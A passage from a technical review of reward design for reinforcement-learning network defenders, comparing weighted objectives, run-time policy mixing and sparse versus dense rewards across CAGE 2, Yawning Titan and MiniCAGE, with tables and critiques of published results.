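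Giving up defence points gains much less access beyond weights of 0.4 for defence and 0.6 for access. Moving from equal weights to (0.4, 0.6) gains about 4 access points for each defence point lost, while moving on to (0.3, 0.7) gains only 0.6. At (0.4, 0.6), it takes at least 0.67 access points to make up for a lost defence point, so behaving like the (0.3, 0.7) agent would have lowered this agent's weighted reward. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe the (0.4, 0.6) agent's effect on defence as minimal, but it lost 69 per cent more defence points than the agent trained only on defence. The difference of 473 points is equivalent to 47 steps of disruption.

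Cutting the defence weight to zero, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0, 1), raised access by less than 1 per cent but added 1,846 points of defence losses. In the team's example episode with zero defence weight, the attacker reached the operational server and disrupted it. An objective with zero weight has no influence even when two policies are nearly tied on everything else, so a small positive weight can prevent a great deal of damage.

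At six of the eleven weightings, another agent in the table would have scored higher than the agent trained for that weighting. At equal weights, for instance, the agent trained at (0.4, 0.6) would score 1,829, compared with 1,394 for the agent trained at equal weights. Discounting during training may explain some of the small differences, but probably not one this large, so some agents evidently failed to find the best policy for their weights. With only one agent per pair of weights, it is hard to tell how much of the curve's shape is due to the network and how much to luck in training.

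The smooth spread of results may be partly due to imperfect training. The equal-weights agent lies below the straight line between the agents trained with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), so one of those two agents scores higher at any weights. Perfectly trained agents might have clustered at fewer points and left a gap in the middle.

### Other ways to cover the trade-off

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach policies in such a gap. When O'Driscoll and colleagues used it instead of the weighted sum, more of the agents clustered at the extremes and a few scored slightly higher.

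They took the method from Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, who trained simulated attackers to help test a network's security. The attackers had to balance reaching a target in few actions against gaining access to more of the network. Over a range of weights, the Chebyshev version found attackers that did better on both objectives than many of those found with a weighted sum. Yang and Liu plot the best agents found by each method but give no measure of variation between runs.

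Both studies apply the Chebyshev rule inside the learning update and not to each policy's total return, so neither is a clean test of the rule. Yang and Liu replace the critic's value with its largest weighted distance from the best value seen so far. This distance gets smaller as results improve, but their printed formula uses it as if it were a value, which gets larger. The code would therefore need to reverse the distance's sign for the update to favour better states. It is also unclear whether improving these estimates step by step minimises the largest shortfall over a whole episode.

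Another approach trains a single network to cover all the trade-offs. A Pareto-conditioned network takes as input its observation, a desired return for each objective and a time limit. It learns from its best past episodes which actions led to such returns. The user can then ask for more defence or more access without retraining it. O'Driscoll and colleagues trained theirs for 48 hours and 10 million steps, about the same as training eleven PPO agents for 4 hours and 750,000 steps each.

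They then set the network's target returns to those of each of the eleven PPO agents in turn. The results were much the same whatever the target. Access was usually higher and defence usually worse than the PPO agents had achieved, and the results varied greatly between episodes. The team attributes this to the randomness of the game. If a risky policy happens to do well in one episode, the network learns from that episode as an example of how to get a high return, even though repeating the same actions will usually give a lower one.

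One of the team's measures of progress was hypervolume, the area between the Pareto front and a reference point that should be worse than every useful policy. The team set the reference point at −500 for defence and 6,500 for access, which is better than all eleven PPO agents on both objectives. By the usual definition, none of those agents would have added to the hypervolume. This would make the measure uninformative, though it need not have affected what the network learned.

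### A bonus for confidentiality, integrity or availability

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) compares adding an objective during training with adding it afterwards. It uses a version of CAGE 2 with an added authentication server, database server and web server. Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers, integrity on the authentication and web servers, and availability on all three. The ordinary reward does not cover these servers, so a standard PPO defender has no incentive to protect them.

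The servers and the method of scoring damage to them come from Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Their "resilience drop" adds up the successful disruptions of each server:

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i \sum_j n_j\,c_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, $n_j$ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupts server $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is how much that disruption harms goal $i$. Cadet and colleagues use these weights for scoring, not training, so an operator can re-score the same attack under different priorities. In one attack on their PPO defender, the web server took most of the damage, and raising the weight on availability from 1/3 to 0.8 made the score worse.

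Mujtaba and colleagues set the weights to 0.6 for confidentiality and 0.2 each for integrity and availability, with equal costs. A step of disruption then counts as 1.0 on the authentication server, 0.8 on the database and 0.4 on the website. A designer who looked only at the three goals might not notice that disruption to the database counts twice as much as disruption to the website.

For training, they added a bonus to the ordinary reward:

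$$r_t = \tilde{r}_t + \lambda\,b_t$$

The bonus $b_t$ is 1 if the defender's action helps the chosen goal and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.0. $\tilde{r}_t$ is the CAGE 2 reward after normalising and clipping. A $\lambda$ of 3 therefore makes one helpful action worth three standard deviations of the ordinary reward, or less if the code then clips a large penalty. The designer cannot tell from $\lambda$ alone how many restores or steps of disruption the bonus should outweigh.

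The alignment score is the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the goal. The table shows the scores, averaged over five trained agents, against an attacker that targeted the three kinds of critical server.

| Machines in the network | Critical servers | Confidentiality, $\lambda = 3$ | Integrity, $\lambda = 3$ | Availability, $\lambda = 3$ | Average of the three, $\lambda = 1.5$ |
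|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 31 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 46 | 9 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 61 | 12 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a bonus of 3, the average score was 0.91 on the smallest network but 0.09 on the largest, even though the team had increased training with the size of the network. They suggest that the bonus became too rare or too weak relative to the ordinary reward as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. For example, if the attacker has just taken one server, a random action has about a 1 in 16 chance of targeting the right machine in the smallest network and 1 in 61 in the largest.

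The bonus for saving each server may also have shrunk as the networks grew. The team divided the bonus by the highest attainable score for the goal. If that maximum counts all the relevant servers, saving one server earns only a quarter as much in the largest network as in the smallest. This would fit the earlier collapse of availability, which depends on the most servers. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a $\lambda$ of 3 with 12 servers should then work like a $\lambda$ of 1.5 with 6, but the scores were 0.09 and 0.27. Training with a larger $\lambda$ on the larger networks would show how much of the collapse is due to the smaller bonus.

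Agents can protect a network well despite a low alignment score. On the largest network, agents trained for confidentiality chose a helpful action in only 6 per cent of steps, yet their resilience drop was 0.35, compared with 0.61 for standard PPO. Agents that chose a helpful action at every step did only slightly better, with a drop of 0.31. For availability, however, the bonus had no effect on the resilience drop.

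### Mixing two policies at run time

The alternative is to leave the trained defender alone and combine it with a second policy while it runs:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is what the defender observes, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the PPO policy and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ is a policy that favours actions that serve the chosen goal. $\pi_{\text{align}}$ needs no reinforcement learning. It scores each action by its immediate effect on the goal and gives actions with better scores higher probabilities. An operator can change $\alpha$ at any time.

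Drawing an action from this mixture is the same as tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide which policy acts. The alignment score should therefore be close to $\alpha$ if the PPO policy never picks a helpful action and the other policy always does. The measured scores fit this on every network, at 0.50 to 0.53 for an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and 1.00 for an $\alpha$ of 1. These steady scores mostly follow from the formula, though the team presents them as evidence that the method works at larger scales. The resilience drop and the ordinary reward are better evidence of that.

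The next table shows the reward against the same attacker, with the resilience drop in brackets. For both, values closer to zero are better. The "Switching" variant uses the second policy only after an attack on a critical server.

| Defender | 16 machines, confidentiality | 16 machines, availability | 61 machines, confidentiality | 61 machines, availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | −3,199 (0.61) | −3,199 (0.61) | −9,248 (0.63) | −9,248 (0.63) |
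| Standard PPO | −588 (0.61) | −588 (0.61) | −2,358 (0.61) | −2,358 (0.61) |
| Bonus in training, $\lambda = 3$ | −723 (0.27) | −1,146 (0.01) | −4,028 (0.35) | −2,938 (0.61) |
| Mixing, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −991 (0.29) | −1,947 (0.15) | −4,560 (0.31) | −17,833 (0.14) |
| Second policy only, $\alpha = 1$ | −3,648 (0.27) | −5,492 (0.09) | −16,992 (0.31) | −47,764 (0.08) |
| Switching | −970 (0.28) | −1,842 (0.08) | −4,332 (0.32) | −17,074 (0.08) |

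On the small network, mixing lowers reward much more as $\alpha$ increases. For confidentiality, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 adds 404 points of loss and an $\alpha$ of 1 adds 3,061, but the resilience drop is nearly the same for both, so the lower value gives most of the protection with far less loss. The training bonus did at least as well on this network, with a smaller loss in reward.

On the large network, mixing still protected availability when the bonus had failed, but the mixed defender lost nearly twice as many points as one that only monitored the network. Cadet and colleagues observed that an attacker who has taken a critical service keeps disrupting it if nobody intervenes. In the version used by Mujtaba and colleagues, this disruption does not lower the ordinary reward any further, because that reward does not include those servers. Repeatedly removing the attacker from them may push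 it towards machines that the reward does include. The team also suggests that availability is harder to protect because it involves every critical server.

The same shifting of attacks may explain why the resilience drop stayed near 0.3 for defenders trained for confidentiality. They leave the website unprotected, and each step of disruption there counts 0.4. If the attacker disrupted the website in about two thirds of steps, the drop would be 0.27. Defenders trained for integrity protect the website but not the database, which counts 0.8. Their drop on the small network was 0.55, again about two thirds of the maximum. An operator who picks a single goal may therefore move the damage from one server to another.

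Mixing also has a limit that no choice of $\alpha$ can remove. The PPO policy learned which actions are best when it also makes every later decision, so its multi-step plans can fail partway through if another policy takes half the turns. An agent trained on both objectives can learn to allow for this if training succeeds.

### Switching after an attack

Mujtaba and colleagues' switching rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 when the defender sees that an attacker has disrupted a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise. Its main advantage is that it barely worsens the defender's score when the attacker leaves those servers alone. Against an attacker that targeted only the operational server, the switching defenders lost between 716 and 731 points on the small network, and standard PPO lost 729. Mixing the policies with $\alpha$ at 0.5 raised the loss to between 804 and 817, and using only the second policy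 raised it to almost 3,000.

Switching saves much less against an attacker that targets the critical servers throughout. On the small network, it lost 2 to 8 per cent fewer points than mixing at 0.5. It did better against fast attackers that knew the layout and went straight for a critical server, although none of the defenders had met such attackers in training. On the largest network, switching reduced the resilience drop from between 0.69 and 0.88 to between 0.14 and 0.18, but its losses were 16 to 30 per cent higher than those of standard PPO. The training bonus was less reliable there, with drops of 0.38, 0.14 and 0.67 for the three goals.

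The rule reacts only to harm that has already happened. If the attacker disrupts a server at one step, the defender cannot respond until the next step, and it may take longer if the disruption does not show up in its observations. Even a one-step delay may be too long to protect confidentiality, because restoring a server does not recover stolen data. The team proposes responding to early signs of an attack instead, although false alarms would bring back some of the drawbacks of mixing.

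O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried switching between two agents trained with different weights. Halfway through an episode, they replaced the agent trained only on defence with the one trained only on access, and then tried the reverse. Behaviour changed after each switch. Switching agents avoids relying on a policy that considers only immediate effects, but it requires a trained agent for every set of priorities. An agent that takes over a badly compromised network may also face situations it rarely saw in training.

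Run-time mixing comes from *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of text-based adventure games. An agent trained only for points earned 29.7 per cent of those available and committed 62 per cent more ethical violations than an agent acting at random. Mixing at 0.5 brought violations down to the random agent's level but cut the points to 15.6 per cent. An agent penalised for harmful actions during training committed only 6 per cent more violations than the random agent and earned 27.7 per cent of available points. As on the small network, when training on both objectives worked, it lost less reward than run-time mixing.

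The 2025 study also used mixing to undo such training, by combining the agents trained to avoid harm with a policy that favoured it. Violations rose as $\alpha$ increased, and for deception, killing and intended harm they came close to the level of agents trained only for points. Anyone able to change $\alpha$ or replace the second policy in a network defender could reverse the defender's priorities in the same way, so both need as much protection as the servers.

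## Simple and detailed rewards compared in network defence

The defenders in the last section had extra objectives on top of the CAGE 2 reward. In 2026, Bates and colleagues instead removed most of that reward's components. Their simplest reward gives 1 point for each step in which no machine is compromised and nothing otherwise, so the designer has no ratios to set. Agents trained on it usually defended better than agents trained on detailed penalties. The evidence for this is strong in a very simple simulator and much weaker in CAGE 2.

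### Five rewards and a common score

In Yawning Titan, the team arranged between 2 and 50 machines in a line and let the attacker in at one fixed machine. The attacker attacks another machine in 90 per cent of steps, always successfully, and does nothing in the rest. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in a second set of experiments it can also place a decoy.

The other simulator, MiniCAGE, is a much faster version of CAGE 2. Emerson and colleagues built it and ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders in both versions. The scores matched almost perfectly. Bates and colleagues used only the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE.

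| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not used |
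| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

In MiniCAGE, "no machine" has to leave out User 0, which the attacker always holds.

Agents trained on different rewards need a common score. The usual choice, the reward at the end of each step, can miss attacks. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the step ends clean and the reward does not record the attack. The team therefore counted compromised machines both during the step and at its end, and used the larger number:

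$$\text{Score}_t = \max\left(m_t^{\text{during}},\ m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If three machines are compromised and the defender then restores one, the score is 3, although only two remain compromised at the end. The team calls this the ground-truth score, and lower is better.

The best possible score in Yawning Titan depends on who moves first. If the attacker moves first, it takes a machine in 90 per cent of steps before the defender can respond, so the best average score is 0.9. If the defender moves first and has decoys, the score can reach 0. In a third arrangement, the first mover is chosen at random and then alternates each step, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

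For each combination of reward, network size and order, the team trained 25 agents and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They measured risk by averaging the worst 5 per cent of results. They used mostly default PPO and DQN settings and did not search for better ones.

### Results in Yawning Titan

The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step, across all network sizes and orders.

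| Reward | PPO, with decoys | Worst 5 per cent | PPO, without decoys | DQN, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 4.58 | 1.48 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 6.03 | 5.44 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 5.84 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 9.92 | 5.98 |

The gap widened as the networks grew. These are the averages for PPO with decoys:

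| Machines | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Dense negative | Complex dense negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.28 | – |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 3.21 | 4.03 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.69 | 8.19 | 8.46 |
| 50 | 9.75 | 6.58 | 17.78 | 16.06 |

The paper prints 8.73 for the missing entry, which is impossible in a network of five machines. The overall average of 6.21 implies a value of about 1.65.

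With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of the two better sparse rewards found the best policy, while none of the 50 agents trained on dense rewards did. But when the attacker and defender alternated who moved first, most PPO agents failed, whatever their reward. On 50 machines, an average of 18 were compromised with the sparse positive-negative reward, 27 with the sparse positive one, and 31 to 32 with the dense ones.

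The sparse positive reward also did badly when the defender moved first and had no decoys. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, explains that even a perfect defender rarely receives this reward. The attacker moves last in every step and attacks 90 per cent of the time, so the network is clean at the end of only one step in ten.

| Machines | Sparse positive | Dense negative |
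|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Adding the penalty for losing every machine largely solved this problem. With the sparse positive-negative reward, all 25 agents found the best policy on ten machines. The penalty probably helps because a poor defender rarely has a clean network but still learns something from losing every machine. The 2026 paper gives a score of 14.31 for this reward on 50 machines, but based on the paper's averages it should be about 1.43, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.

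DQN was another exception when the defender moved first and had decoys. The dense negative reward led to an average of 0.77 compromised machines, compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two better sparse rewards.

The team also reports that sparse rewards make training more reliable, but its reliability measures are hard to compare across rewards. One measure is how much the training curve fluctuates around its trend, which was more than twenty times higher for the dense rewards than for the sparse positive one. The published formula uses the raw reward, which can reach −50 a step with a dense reward on 50 machines but stays between −1 and 1 with a sparse one. Unless the team rescaled the curves first, part of the difference comes from the larger scale of the dense rewards. An agent that has stopped improving also has a smooth curve, which may be why the sparse negative reward did well on this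 measure.

The other measure compares the final rewards of the 25 runs after subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If that is the standard deviation across runs, doubling every run's distance from the average leaves the measure unchanged. The sparse positive and dense negative rewards both scored 0.12. The number of runs that reached the best policy is easier to interpret, and it was clearly higher with the sparse rewards when the attacker moved first.

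### Different goals or poor learning

The sparse negative reward failed because it sets a different goal. It penalises only the loss of every machine, so a defender that saves one machine out of 50 gets the same reward as one that saves them all. With decoys and the attacker moving first, agents trained on it averaged the highest possible reward, 0.0, while 9.3 machines were compromised in an average step, so they could learn nothing more from it. Bates and colleagues describe the problem as a signal that vanishes as the defender improves.

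The dense rewards failed for another reason. Agents trained on them missed a policy that would have scored far higher on the same rewards. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine in every step and ended every step with a clean network. That policy would earn 0 on the dense negative reward, which is the maximum, but agents trained on that reward earned −493 per episode on average. On the complex dense reward, a hundred restores at 0.5 points each would give −50, but agents trained on it earned −658. The sparse positive and dense negative rewards have the same best policy when the attacker moves first, so the difference in results comes from how well PPO learned it.

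The size of the rewards, rather than their sparsity, may explain that difference, because the dense rewards were also much larger. With 50 machines and a discount of 0.99, the return of a fully compromised network over 100 steps is about −3,170 under the dense negative reward, while the sparse positive return is at most about 63. The team had found, by adding a constant to the reward, that large values can disrupt PPO when the policy and the critic share one clipping limit. Dense rewards also get larger as the network grows, which would explain why the gap grew with network size. Dividing the dense reward by the number of machines would test this explanation without changing the best policy, but the team did not try it.

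They tested whether the sign of the reward matters. One new reward subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, giving 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. The other gave +1 for each healthy machine instead of −1 for each compromised one. The table shows average scores on ten machines with decoys, and the number of optimal runs out of 25 in brackets.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating order |
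|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 (25) | 0.00 (25) | 0.99 |
| The same, minus 1 | 0.90 (25) | 0.00 (25) | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | 1.82 (7) | 1.48 (4) | 6.33 |
| Dense positive | 1.64 (12) | 1.15 (15) | 6.80 |

Changing the sign of the sparse reward made little difference to the results, and making the dense reward positive still left its results well short of those from the sparse rewards, so the team is right that a positive sign does not explain their main result. The sign did have some effect on the dense rewards. Across runs with and without decoys, 59 of 100 dense positive agents found the best policy when the order was fixed, compared with 38 of 100 dense negative agents.

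This experiment does not show whether the size of the rewards affects learning, because the dense positive reward covers as wide a range as the dense negative one. PPO could cope with values of around −63 when trained on the sparse reward minus 1, but on ten machines the dense negative reward can produce values ten times as large in magnitude.

### How priorities moved in CAGE 2

In MiniCAGE, the differences between rewards were much smaller.

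| Reward | PPO, average | PPO, worst 5 per cent | DQN, average | DQN, worst 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 1.48 | 2.97 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 1.51 | 2.85 |
| Default CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.32 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 2.75 | 3.65 |

The scores probably include User 0, since they are close to 1 plus the number of other machines under the attacker's full control. Without it, the PPO averages are about 0.29 for the sparse positive reward and 0.41 for the default one. A standard calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a P-value of about 0.04, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Scores under the sparse positive-negative reward did not differ clearly from those under the default.

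Bates and colleagues write in their conference summary that the advantage of the simplest sparse rewards grows with the size and realism of the environment. The advantage did grow with size in Yawning Titan, but it was smaller in CAGE 2, the more realistic of the two simulators. They also describe the sparse rewards as lower in risk, but in MiniCAGE the default reward had the best results in the worst 5 per cent of cases with both algorithms.

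The behaviour of the agents changed more than their scores. The next table gives averages for an episode of 100 steps.

| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user hosts | 62.9 | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.0 | 5.2 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Attacker's root access to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
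| Attacker's root access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's root access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

The sparse positive agents fought the attacker in the user subnet and rarely let it go further. The default agents let it into the enterprise subnet and repeatedly restored machines there, but they almost never let it disrupt the operational server. The sparse positive agents allowed about nine times as many disruptions.

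The weights explain part of this. Under the default reward, a restore carries the same penalty as ten steps with a compromised user host, or one step with a compromised server. The sparse positive reward has no restore penalty, and a step earns 0 whether the attacker has compromised one user host or is disrupting the operational server. Once the attacker holds anything beyond User 0, the defender loses nothing more if the attacker goes on to disrupt that server, except that recovery may take longer. The sparse reward therefore still sets relative weights, with equal weight on every kind of compromise and none on restores.

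Poor learning must explain another part. The sparse positive-negative reward only adds a penalty for disruption to the sparse positive one, and adding that penalty can never make more disruption optimal. Yet disruptions rose from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode. Unless discounting accounts for the increase, training failed to find the best policy for at least one of the two rewards.

The default agents also did badly on their own reward, losing 99 points per episode. Kiely and colleagues report that at least thirteen entries in the original contest lost only 11 to 31 points to the same attacker. Some of those agents had more elaborate designs, but plain PPO can do nearly as well. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained it on the default CAGE 2 reward for 300,000 steps, about an eighth of the training in the MiniCAGE study, and it lost 21.5 points. They used an entropy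 bonus and normalisation, and Bates and colleagues list neither among their PPO settings.

The MiniCAGE experiment thus compares sparse rewards with a poorly trained version of the default. An agent that loses 21.5 points can average at most 21.5 restores per episode, because each restore carries a penalty of 1. The sparse positive agents made 66 restores and the default agents made 86. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use restores sparingly without a penalty for them. This is true when the sparse positive agents are compared with the experiment's own default agents, but not when they are compared with a well-trained default agent. In Yawning Titan, with decoys and the attacker moving first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine in all 100 steps, more often than the dense-reward agents.

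### How the ranking depends on the evaluator's weights

The ground-truth score does not depend on the training reward, but it has its own weights. It counts a user host and the operational server equally and leaves out both restores and disruption, which makes it similar to the sparse positive reward. An agent trained on the default reward may, correctly under that reward, leave a user host to the attacker for a few steps to avoid a restore, which lowers its ground-truth score. In Yawning Titan, the fairest comparison is therefore with the dense negative reward, which also counts machines equally and has no restore penalty.

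Bates and colleagues also scored the MiniCAGE agents on the original CAGE 2 reward. The last column of the table gives the total CAGE 2 penalty for the published counts of restores, lost machines and disruptions.

| Training reward | Mean score per step | Median score per step | Loss per 100 steps, from the mean | Loss per 100 steps, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | −1.37 | −0.97 | 137 | 73 |
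| Sparse positive-negative | −1.01 | −0.96 | 101 | 110 |
| Default | −0.99 | −1.09 | 99 | 116 |
| Sparse negative | −2.25 | −2.04 | 225 | 92 |

The default reward is best by mean and the sparse positive reward is clearly worse, but the sparse positive reward is better than the default by median. A factory owner should give more attention to the mean, because the median hardly reflects rare, large losses such as the disruptions that the 10-point penalty is meant to prevent.

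The published counts rank these two rewards in the opposite order. Disruption may explain part of the mismatch. If the 10-point penalty continues to apply until the defender restores the server, as described in the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the total penalty for a single disruption can be many times larger. This could explain why the sparse positive agents lost more than expected from their counts, but not why the default agents lost less. The size of the gap on the original score is therefore uncertain.

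If the counts are taken at face value, the default agents have 0.25 fewer disruptions per episode than the sparse positive agents, but lose about 26.6 more points under the CAGE 2 penalties for lost machines, leaving restores aside. They are therefore the better choice only if preventing one disruption is worth more than about 107 points, which is the penalty for 107 steps with an enterprise server under the attacker's control. That value seems too high for an office network, but may be too low for a factory whose production line stops.

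Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra disruptions. The sparse agents may have explored too little, which better settings could correct. Or the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker busy there, which they consider unacceptable in practice. The contest results count against the second explanation, because an agent that loses only 11 points in an average episode can have allowed at most 11 steps of server access and one disruption.

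Evaluators' weights also matter in the newer CAGE 4 task, where a team of agents defends a larger network. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) compares the task's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert scored 50.89 points better, but 40.3 of those points came from a one-point penalty for each restore, which the task's published reward tables do not list. Without the penalty, the gap would be about 10.6 points. Test runs of the same KEEP policy, differing only in its random choices, had scores up to 14.9 points apart.

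Bates and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that real attackers do not take turns and may adapt to the defender. The ground-truth score also requires the true state of the network, which is known only in a simulator. Sparse rewards worked well partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives the reward from the beginning. A defender that takes over a badly compromised network would have to return it to a clean state before receiving any positive reward. Hicks and colleagues also favour sparse rewards when episodes start clean, but Bates is the second author of that paper, so it is not independent support.

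### Other ways to guide a defender's learning

Potential-based shaping could in principle give an agent frequent feedback without changing the best policy. Bates and colleagues leave open whether it can work when the defender sees only part of the network. Martinez and colleagues tried it in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, calculating the potential from the defender's observations. The potential is lower when the visible compromise is more serious or affects a more important machine. The shaping terms still cancel over an episode, apart from the first and last potentials.

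They compared this with a bonus based on a language model's advice. After every ten batches of training, the language model was given a summary of recent attacks and recommended an action for each affected machine. PPO received a bonus of up to 0.01 if it chose a recommended action when a machine was newly compromised. The trained defender does not use the language model. The table gives the average scores after 300,000 steps, using the best of three shaping strengths.

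| Task and attacker | Plain PPO | Potential-based shaping | Language-model bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Shaping beat plain PPO at the end of training in only one of the four cases. In CAGE 2 it was slightly ahead after 100,000 steps, by 1.6 points against B-line and 7.2 against Meander, and then fell behind. Shaping should barely affect which policy is best, so it probably made learning harder. The defender's alerts miss some attacks and include false alarms, so a potential based on them adds noise to the reward.

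Agents trained with the bonus did best in all four cases, although the bonus's form does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the bonus is in the same units as the penalties, it is too small to exploit, because an agent that lets a user host be compromised and then restores it loses at least 1.1 points and gains at most 0.01. If the code instead adds the bonus to normalised rewards, its size relative to the penalties depends on the divisor. Martinez and colleagues tested each agent on only 20 episodes and do not state how many agents they trained, so the final differences of 2 to 4 points in CAGE 2 could be due to chance. The lead over plain PPO after 100,000 steps was much larger, at 28 points against B-line and 41 against Meander.

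*Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, 2026) also reports that agents learned faster and defended better with a more detailed reward on several simulated networks. This reward periodically included the importance of each machine and the current state of compromise.

Detailed rewards can also reduce the amount of training data that language-model agents need. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for the final outcome alone with rewards that also checked at least three intermediate steps. Adding the checks helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts at each task. Such checks measure progress towards a single goal, whereas the CAGE 2 penalties also set priorities between several goals.

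The effect of setting such priorities by hand can be hard to predict. In the Cyberwheel experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, one proactive defender placed decoys in 39.5 per cent of its actions before the first damage with the aggressive attacker's rewards, and in 35.1 per cent with the stealthy attacker's. The other proactive defender placed them less often with the aggressive attacker's rewards, in 22.4 per cent of these actions compared with 34.2 per cent.

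## Setting and checking the priorities in a security agent's reward

A designer can check the priorities in a reward before training an agent. Any two weights imply an exchange rate, and the people who run the network don't need to know any reinforcement learning to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

### Turning weights into questions

For CAGE 2, the questions would include these.

| Exchange rate in the reward | Question for the operator |
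|---|---|
| One restore = ten steps with a lost user host | Would you leave an attacker on an office computer for nine steps to avoid rebuilding it? |
| One restore = one step with a lost server | Is rebuilding a server as bad as leaving it to an attacker for one step? |
| One step of disruption = ten restores | Would you rebuild nine machines to keep the factory running for one more step? |
| Operational server lost = enterprise server lost | Is losing control of the factory's server no worse than losing any other? |
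| Restoring the operational server = restoring a user host | Is rebuilding the factory's server no more disruptive than rebuilding an office computer? |

The designer must first decide how long a step lasts, because an operator may tolerate an attacker on an office computer for ten seconds but not for ten hours. Some ratios between penalties are easier to judge when expressed as risks. If a restore has a penalty of 1 and a step of disruption has a penalty of 10, and all other losses are ignored, a restore is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of one step of disruption by more than 10 percentage points. An operator who would restore a machine to avoid a 2 per cent chance of a step of stopped production needs a disruption penalty of at least 50, with the restore penalty still at 1.

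In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues list four sources of bias in the CAGE 2 reward. Three concern machines that have the same penalty but differ in importance:

- User hosts all carry the same penalty although some are easier to exploit than others, and the same goes for enterprise hosts.
- The operational server carries the same penalty as an enterprise server although an attacker who holds it can disrupt the factory at once.
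- Operational hosts carry the same penalty as user hosts although they are closer to the operational server.

The return already includes the penalties for what the attacker does next, so losing a machine near the target leads to a lower value than losing a distant one, even if the penalties for the two machines are equal. Raising the penalty for the nearer machine would count the same danger twice. If the designer only wants the agent to notice the danger sooner, a potential-based reward term can do that without changing the best policy. Different penalties make sense if the compromise itself does different amounts of harm, for example because one server holds customer records.

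Bates and colleagues also warn that the low penalty for operational hosts would fail against an attacker who moved through them. But the B-line attacker never touches those hosts, so an agent trained only against B-line would never incur the penalty, whatever its size. To learn from the penalty, the agent would have to train against an attacker that does use those hosts.

The remaining bias comes from the restore penalty, which weighs the harm of restoring a machine against the harm of leaving it compromised. The penalty for one restore equals the penalty for losing a user host for ten steps. Bates and colleagues argue that this favours restoring enterprise machines and leaving user hosts alone, although the attacker needs a user host to get any further.

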